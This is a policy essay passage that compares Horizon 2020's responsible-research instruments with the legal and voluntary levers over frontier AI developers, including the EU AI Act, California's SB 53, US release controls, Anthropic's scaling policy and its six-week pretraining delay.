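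Press reports linked Claude, made by the top-ranked company, Anthropic, to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 girls (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that even using it in the strike would not have broken the company's rules, because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, objects that the rules restrict certain uses but do not deal with outcomes. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work but still gave the company the highest grade. Claude's role in the strike is unclear, but a high grade for policies and transparency does not rule out involvement in serious harm.

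Still, written policies give outsiders something to hold companies to. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. They could tell only because the companies had published those promises. Axios covered the retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which is the kind of publicity the institute wants. It is harder to tell whether such publicity works, since the four companies weakened their promises while the institute was grading them.

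The index is a poor guide to which of two similar companies is safer. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and one reviewer's opinion could reverse their order. The institute also has a position that low grades for voluntary efforts support. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that only binding safety standards for everyone can work. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the institute publishes its indicators and evidence so that others can check them. The index is most useful for finding out what a company has failed to publish or has stopped promising.

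### Is a weak indicator better than none?

There is a good case for collecting imperfect figures. Without any, the Commission could say almost nothing in its final evaluation about whether Horizon 2020 had changed research for the better. Crude figures can also expose a gap that nobody can explain away, such as a €50 million programme with no money for testing. A funder that refuses to measure responsibility will still measure publications, patents and jobs, so the people in charge of responsibility will be the only ones without figures in a budget dispute.

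The case against using indicators is that a bad one can do more damage than having none. Strand and colleagues warn that organisations may set up a team to produce the required data while everyone else carries on as before. They also point to universities, where rewards for research output led academics to write more and neglect their teaching. People who used to consult patients because they thought it was right may start doing it for the score, and stop when the score no longer counts. A good score can also reassure the public about research that nobody has examined properly.

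Much of this damage comes from attaching money or prestige to a number that people can easily manipulate. A funder can avoid some of it by using figures on vocabulary, spending and completed procedures only to decide where to look more closely. It also doesn't need new figures every year, since Peter and colleagues found that institutions change slowly. They recommended collecting data every two or three years and suggested using information that applicants already supply, which would spare researchers another questionnaire.

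The money saved could pay for a closer look at a few projects. A funder with 200 grants could pick 20 at random and send two people to each for a week, which would take about one person's working year. The visitors would compare the original plan with what the team did and ask the junior researchers why the plan changed. Inventing a history of decisions that everyone in the laboratory remembers the same way would be much harder for a team than putting the right words in a form.

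## Applying the lessons to frontier AI developers

A public funder can send visitors into a laboratory because it pays for the research there. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so anyone who wants to influence it needs other means, such as laws, access to public computing power, government contracts, control over the release of models, or the companies' own rules.

### The warning from Horizon 2020's industry line

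Even companies that took EU money paid little attention to RRI. The industrial technologies line was meant to attract investment and help businesses grow, and its calls did not mention RRI. People involved in it told Tabarés and colleagues that ethics and gender equality mattered. But they admitted that gender goals often led to only minimal action, and only a few projects treated the RRI keys as more than a formality.

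Binding law got more attention. Some interviewees could imagine connecting RRI with existing rules on privacy and safety. One interviewee in the security line said, "For the company, the ethical dimension is not the most prominent one," but added that the EU's data protection law changed this because the company wanted to meet its mandatory requirements. A law can at least get a company's attention, though this is a single remark, and the ethics appraisal shows how easily people reduce a legal duty to consent forms.

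Frontier AI developers face much greater commercial pressure than most of those grant holders did. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company with that much to gain is unlikely to change its research just because a public body has published a vision of responsibility.

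Governments were nevertheless slow to consider law. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018, written by governments, international organisations, consultancies and others. These organisations were enthusiastic about ethics codes and wary of regulation. Many warned that AI was too uncertain or too hard to define for general rules, but they rarely raised the same doubts about ethics codes. The paper cites researchers who suspect that companies promote such codes partly to delay binding rules.

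They draw six lessons for AI from earlier technologies. Government, companies and civil society should all take part in governing it, with no group dominating. The state should reduce risks, help the public participate and mediate between interests. Benefits to society should come before growth and prestige, and countries should cooperate. The last two lessons are to learn from computing ethics and from responsible innovation. The list is sensible, but Horizon 2020 had much of it on paper. Somebody also needs the power to make companies that don't need grants follow it.

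### Two kinds of duty

Any of these levers can impose a process duty or a threshold duty. Under a process duty, a company has to assess a risk, consult people about it and publish what it finds. It has then complied, whatever the findings. Under a threshold duty, a test result limits what the company may do next. For example, if a model helps untrained people to make a toxin, the company may not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Under a process duty alone, the company could release the same model as soon as it had published the test result.

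Process duties are still useful when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Tests for dangerous abilities are new, and a legislator who wrote a pass mark into law two years ago would probably have chosen the wrong test. Assessments also give outsiders the evidence they need to set a better threshold later. But RRI consisted almost entirely of process duties, and Horizon 2020 showed that people can carry out such duties thoroughly without changing any decisions.

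### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

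Companies that offer general-purpose models must document how they built and tested them, help companies that build products on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, normally those whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, have further duties. They must notify the Commission within two weeks and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also protect the models from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society.

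The Act leaves much of the detail open. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, the finished products, but not for the models inside them. Independent experts supplied most of the missing detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it obeys the law.

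Under the safety and security chapter, a company takes these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks, when it will test its models and what level of risk it will accept. It gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. It identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model.
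3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.
4. It compares the results with the level of risk it said it would accept, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must not go ahead until it has reduced it.
5. It adds safeguards to the model's behaviour and protects the model from theft.
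6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable.
7. It makes named people responsible for each risk, keeps monitoring the model after release and reports serious incidents, within two days for the worst disruptions and 15 for some other harms.

Nearly all of this is procedural. The fourth step is a threshold duty, but the company writes the threshold itself. The AI Office can object. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, and can fine it for refusing. These powers are greater than any that the people running RRI had over grant holders. However, their value depends on whether officials are confident enough to challenge a developer's judgement when they see far less of the model than the developer does.

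### What the research exemptions leave out

The AI Act exempts AI made solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions let a doctoral student, for example, try a new way of training a model without first asking a lawyer. But the exemption for work before release applies equally to a company with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

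Companies that signed the code have promised to start assessing a model during development if they intend to release it. A model that never leaves the company is more likely to fall outside the rules. According to the Act's preamble, purely internal use does not count as putting a model on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model used only to help design the next one.

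That use worries some of the people closest to it, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a legal speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. A law that mainly takes effect at the point of sale would come too late to prevent this.

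The Act also barely covers what developers choose to research. Regulators can ask whether a model is too dangerous to sell, but not whether its developer should have spent the money on better tests for the models that hospitals already use. The Act does not apply to military or national security uses.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

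These companies must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They must not punish employees who report serious dangers. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

SB 53 sets no safety threshold, and a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. But the law turns a voluntary promise into one that the state's attorney general can enforce, at least until the company changes it. It also deals more directly than EU law with models that stay inside the company, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary is much weaker than an inspection, but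 it covers research that the public would otherwise hear nothing about.

Developers disagree about whether states should be able to go further than federal AI law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop states from making their own rules. Amodei would let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if it capped requirements at today's disclosure duties, states could not add a threshold when better tests become available.

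### Public computers and government contracts

Access to public computing power is the policy tool most like a research grant, because a government can attach similar conditions to it. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. A start-up that needs 500 chips for three months might accept a stage gate in return for them. The largest developers can decline such an offer because they already control far more computing power than the cluster is likely to provide.

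Governments control some things that these developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as permission to build a data centre or connect it to the electricity grid. A regulator could make that permission depend on safety tests. But the decision might then fall to local planning officials, who understand noise and water supply but know very little about whether a model can escape human control.

Purchasing gives governments more direct influence. A national health service could refuse to buy any model that outsiders have not tested on its patients' data, so a company that wanted the contract would have to arrange the tests. Public contracts can also make a voluntary rule hard to refuse. When the US government created its scheme for early access to new models, TechTarget questioned whether the scheme would really be voluntary for companies bidding for federal work.

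However, a government can use its contracts to demand fewer safeguards as well as more, depending on the officials who negotiate them. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work.

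### Control over release

The US government's most forceful step against a frontier AI developer was to make it withdraw models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

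Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre persistently criticises the administration, but the sequence of events supports this conclusion.

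The government completed its framework for early access in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether developers could also share models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models from American companies.

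Horizon 2020 had many procedures, but almost nobody could use them to stop anything. American officials, by contrast, can intervene before the decision to release a model is final, but the public cannot see the criteria they use. Even if the withdrawal of Mythos reduced risk, it had little process legitimacy. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The Center for American Progress accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, but points out that a government could secretly use the same power to favour a friendly company.

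Several critics want to keep the power but set rules for its use. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the beginnings of a workable system but should have made it compulsory. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should define each agency's role and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, should lead model testing. A commentary in War on the Rocks also favours a permanent body, arguing that each unpredictable pause in access to American models encourages customers to switch to cheaper Chinese ones.

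Controls on release have inherent limits. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can keep a copy, so a later order to withdraw the model achieves little. Release rules also cannot stop a company from using an unreleased model in its own research.

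### Who may change the threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has contained both kinds of duty. The version in force in May 2025 included a threshold duty, which no government had imposed, to strengthen safeguards before releasing a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with tighter security and filters against questions about such weapons.

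In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It promised instead to delay only if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The new version puts more weight on process, including published safety goals and risk reports every three to six months, some of which outsiders review.

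Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors and has no financial stake in the company. This is a better check than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but everyone involved is still part of the company's own governance.

| Rule | Who sets the safety threshold | Who can hold a model back | Use inside the company |
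|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, though the Commission can object | The company, or the Commission within the EU | Partly covered |
| SB 53 | The company | The company | Covered, mainly through summaries sent to the state |
| US executive order and export controls | The director of the National Security Agency, in secret | The company on paper, and in practice the government | Not covered by the early-access scheme |
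| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board | Anthropic | Covered |

The pressure to change a threshold is greatest when a model has just crossed it, so it matters who can change it. Suppose a company's limit is that no more than 30% of untrained volunteers may complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, and 34% do. The company has already spent a billion dollars on training. It can add safeguards and test again, which may take months, or it can decide that 30% was always too cautious. There may be good scientific reasons for the second choice, which makes it easier to justify. A simple protection would be to let the company revise the limit only for its next model, and only after an outside body has agreed.

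Amodei now proposes moving some of this authority outside the company. His other principles would require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and to submit models for testing by government agencies or government-licensed testers. Companies would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block both releases and internal training, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

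In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports these proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment, but would rather have a government make them than a company with an interest in the answer. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold duty even when the threshold is imprecise.

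Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Like embedded ethicists, they can see how the company works before a decision is final. Their narrower task is to check whether the safety measures are adequate and work as the company describes. They would need protection from dismissal, as company ethics teams do.

Most companies have promised much less. In September 2026 six of them signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. That would make the controls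 harder to abandon, but they would still only require companies to follow a process unless somebody specified a result that would stop a model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related work.

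The delay was a stage gate that Anthropic imposed on itself. The company decided that its standard was too low, and it will also decide when it has met the new one.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the six-week delay if other research continued. In its model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, or 5% to 7% of the delay, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Such estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve. But the effect could be small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to start the big training run, and its competitors have no reason to wait.

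Competition limits how far one company can delay a dangerous capability by waiting. Suppose three companies are on course to build it in 12, 14 and 15 months. If the leader waits one month, the capability arrives one month later. If the leader waits six months, it arrives only two months later, because the second company builds it first. If the third company waits a year, the capability still arrives in 12 months.

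Days of delay are an incomplete measure of risk, though, because Anthropic mainly wanted to make its model better aligned and harder to steal. Suppose each of the three companies independently has a 4% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 11.5%. If one company cuts its own chance by three quarters, to 1%, the total falls by only about a quarter, to 8.8%. That reduction would still be well worth a six-week delay, but nobody has measured how much safer this delay will make Anthropic's model.

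#### A pause before using a new model

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei proposes a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The AI Futures Project estimated how much each wait would delay two milestones if companies observed it throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
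|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model they already had, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their analysis uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it does not independently support the figures in the table.

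A waiting period is a rule that is easy to check and hard to argue with. But, like a stage gate with no panel, it lets a company through just for waiting, even if the company has learned nothing about the model. Combining the waiting period with the tests the company has to pass would deal with this.

#### The race to the top

Amodei defends acting alone by arguing that other companies copy good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also argues that six weeks is a long time when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, agrees that the 14-day wait is useful practice for a stricter rule.

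The argument is plausible for practices that place little burden on developers. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then recommended similar steps. But a company can lose its lead by holding back a model, and here the evidence counts against the argument, since Anthropic and its main competitors have retreated from their promises to pause.

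Mowshowitz has a different objection, that a safety-minded company that tries to lead also encourages everyone else to go faster, which isn't worth it if the best safety practice in the industry is still inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all, especially when the person proposing the pace runs the company that is winning.

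In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Lifland goes further and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects AI to bring great benefits.

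Voluntary restraint therefore seems most useful as a trial. Anthropic can find out whether a 14-day wait is practical and what security work fits into six weeks, and legislators can use the answers. But voluntary restraint is a poor substitute for a rule that also applies to competitors.

### The cost to useful research

Some people fear that these duties will slow research that helps people. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the view that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models, so that developers can experiment without licences and a mass of technical standards. Delaying a model that speeds up drug research is a loss, and the patients who would have benefited may never know about it. When the public lost access to Mythos and Fable, so did anyone using them to find and repair security flaws.

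The fear is most justified when a rule is vague or secret. A researcher who does not know whether an experiment needs approval may drop it, even if officials would have approved it immediately. Compulsory paperwork also burdens small teams most, because a large company can hire people to write it.

Neither problem is a good reason to exempt the few companies that train the most capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves propose rules for large developers instead of rules for particular models or uses. Such rules would spare start-ups and universities duties that make sense only for a company with billions of dollars to spend. A clear threshold can also be less of a burden than a broad process duty, because a developer whose model passes the test doesn't have to justify it further. The test still has to be good, since a crude one could delay a harmless model or allow the release of a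 dangerous one.

Process duties remain necessary for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. A developer can measure how often a model helps someone complete a laboratory task, but no test can settle whether schools should replace teachers with AI. A company has to hear from people outside it to make that sort of decision.

### What each RRI feature would need

Horizon 2020's instruments could reach frontier AI developers only through other powers, and each would lose something in the transfer.

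| RRI feature | Lever it would need | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Public funding for research that companies neglect, and laws against particular kinds of work | Any say in what the companies choose to study with their own money |
| Award criteria | Government contracts that favour developers with stronger safeguards | Much of the force, because a company can live without the contract |
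| Ethics appraisal | A law requiring outside assessment before training and internal use as well as before release | Most questions about purpose, since assessors would concentrate on severe harm |
| Stage gates | A public body with legal power to block a model that crosses a threshold | The simplicity of withholding a payment, because a ban needs evidence and a right of appeal |
| Embedded ethics | A legal right of access for evaluators whom the company cannot dismiss | Some of the researchers' openness, because evaluators report to outsiders |
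| Public engagement | A duty to consult on acceptable risks and to answer in public | Early influence, because companies keep their research plans from competitors |
| Indicators | Compulsory incident reports and test results in a common format | The funder's view of every project, including those that changed or stopped |
| Open access | A duty to publish safety findings | Openness as the general rule, because nobody can recall published weights |
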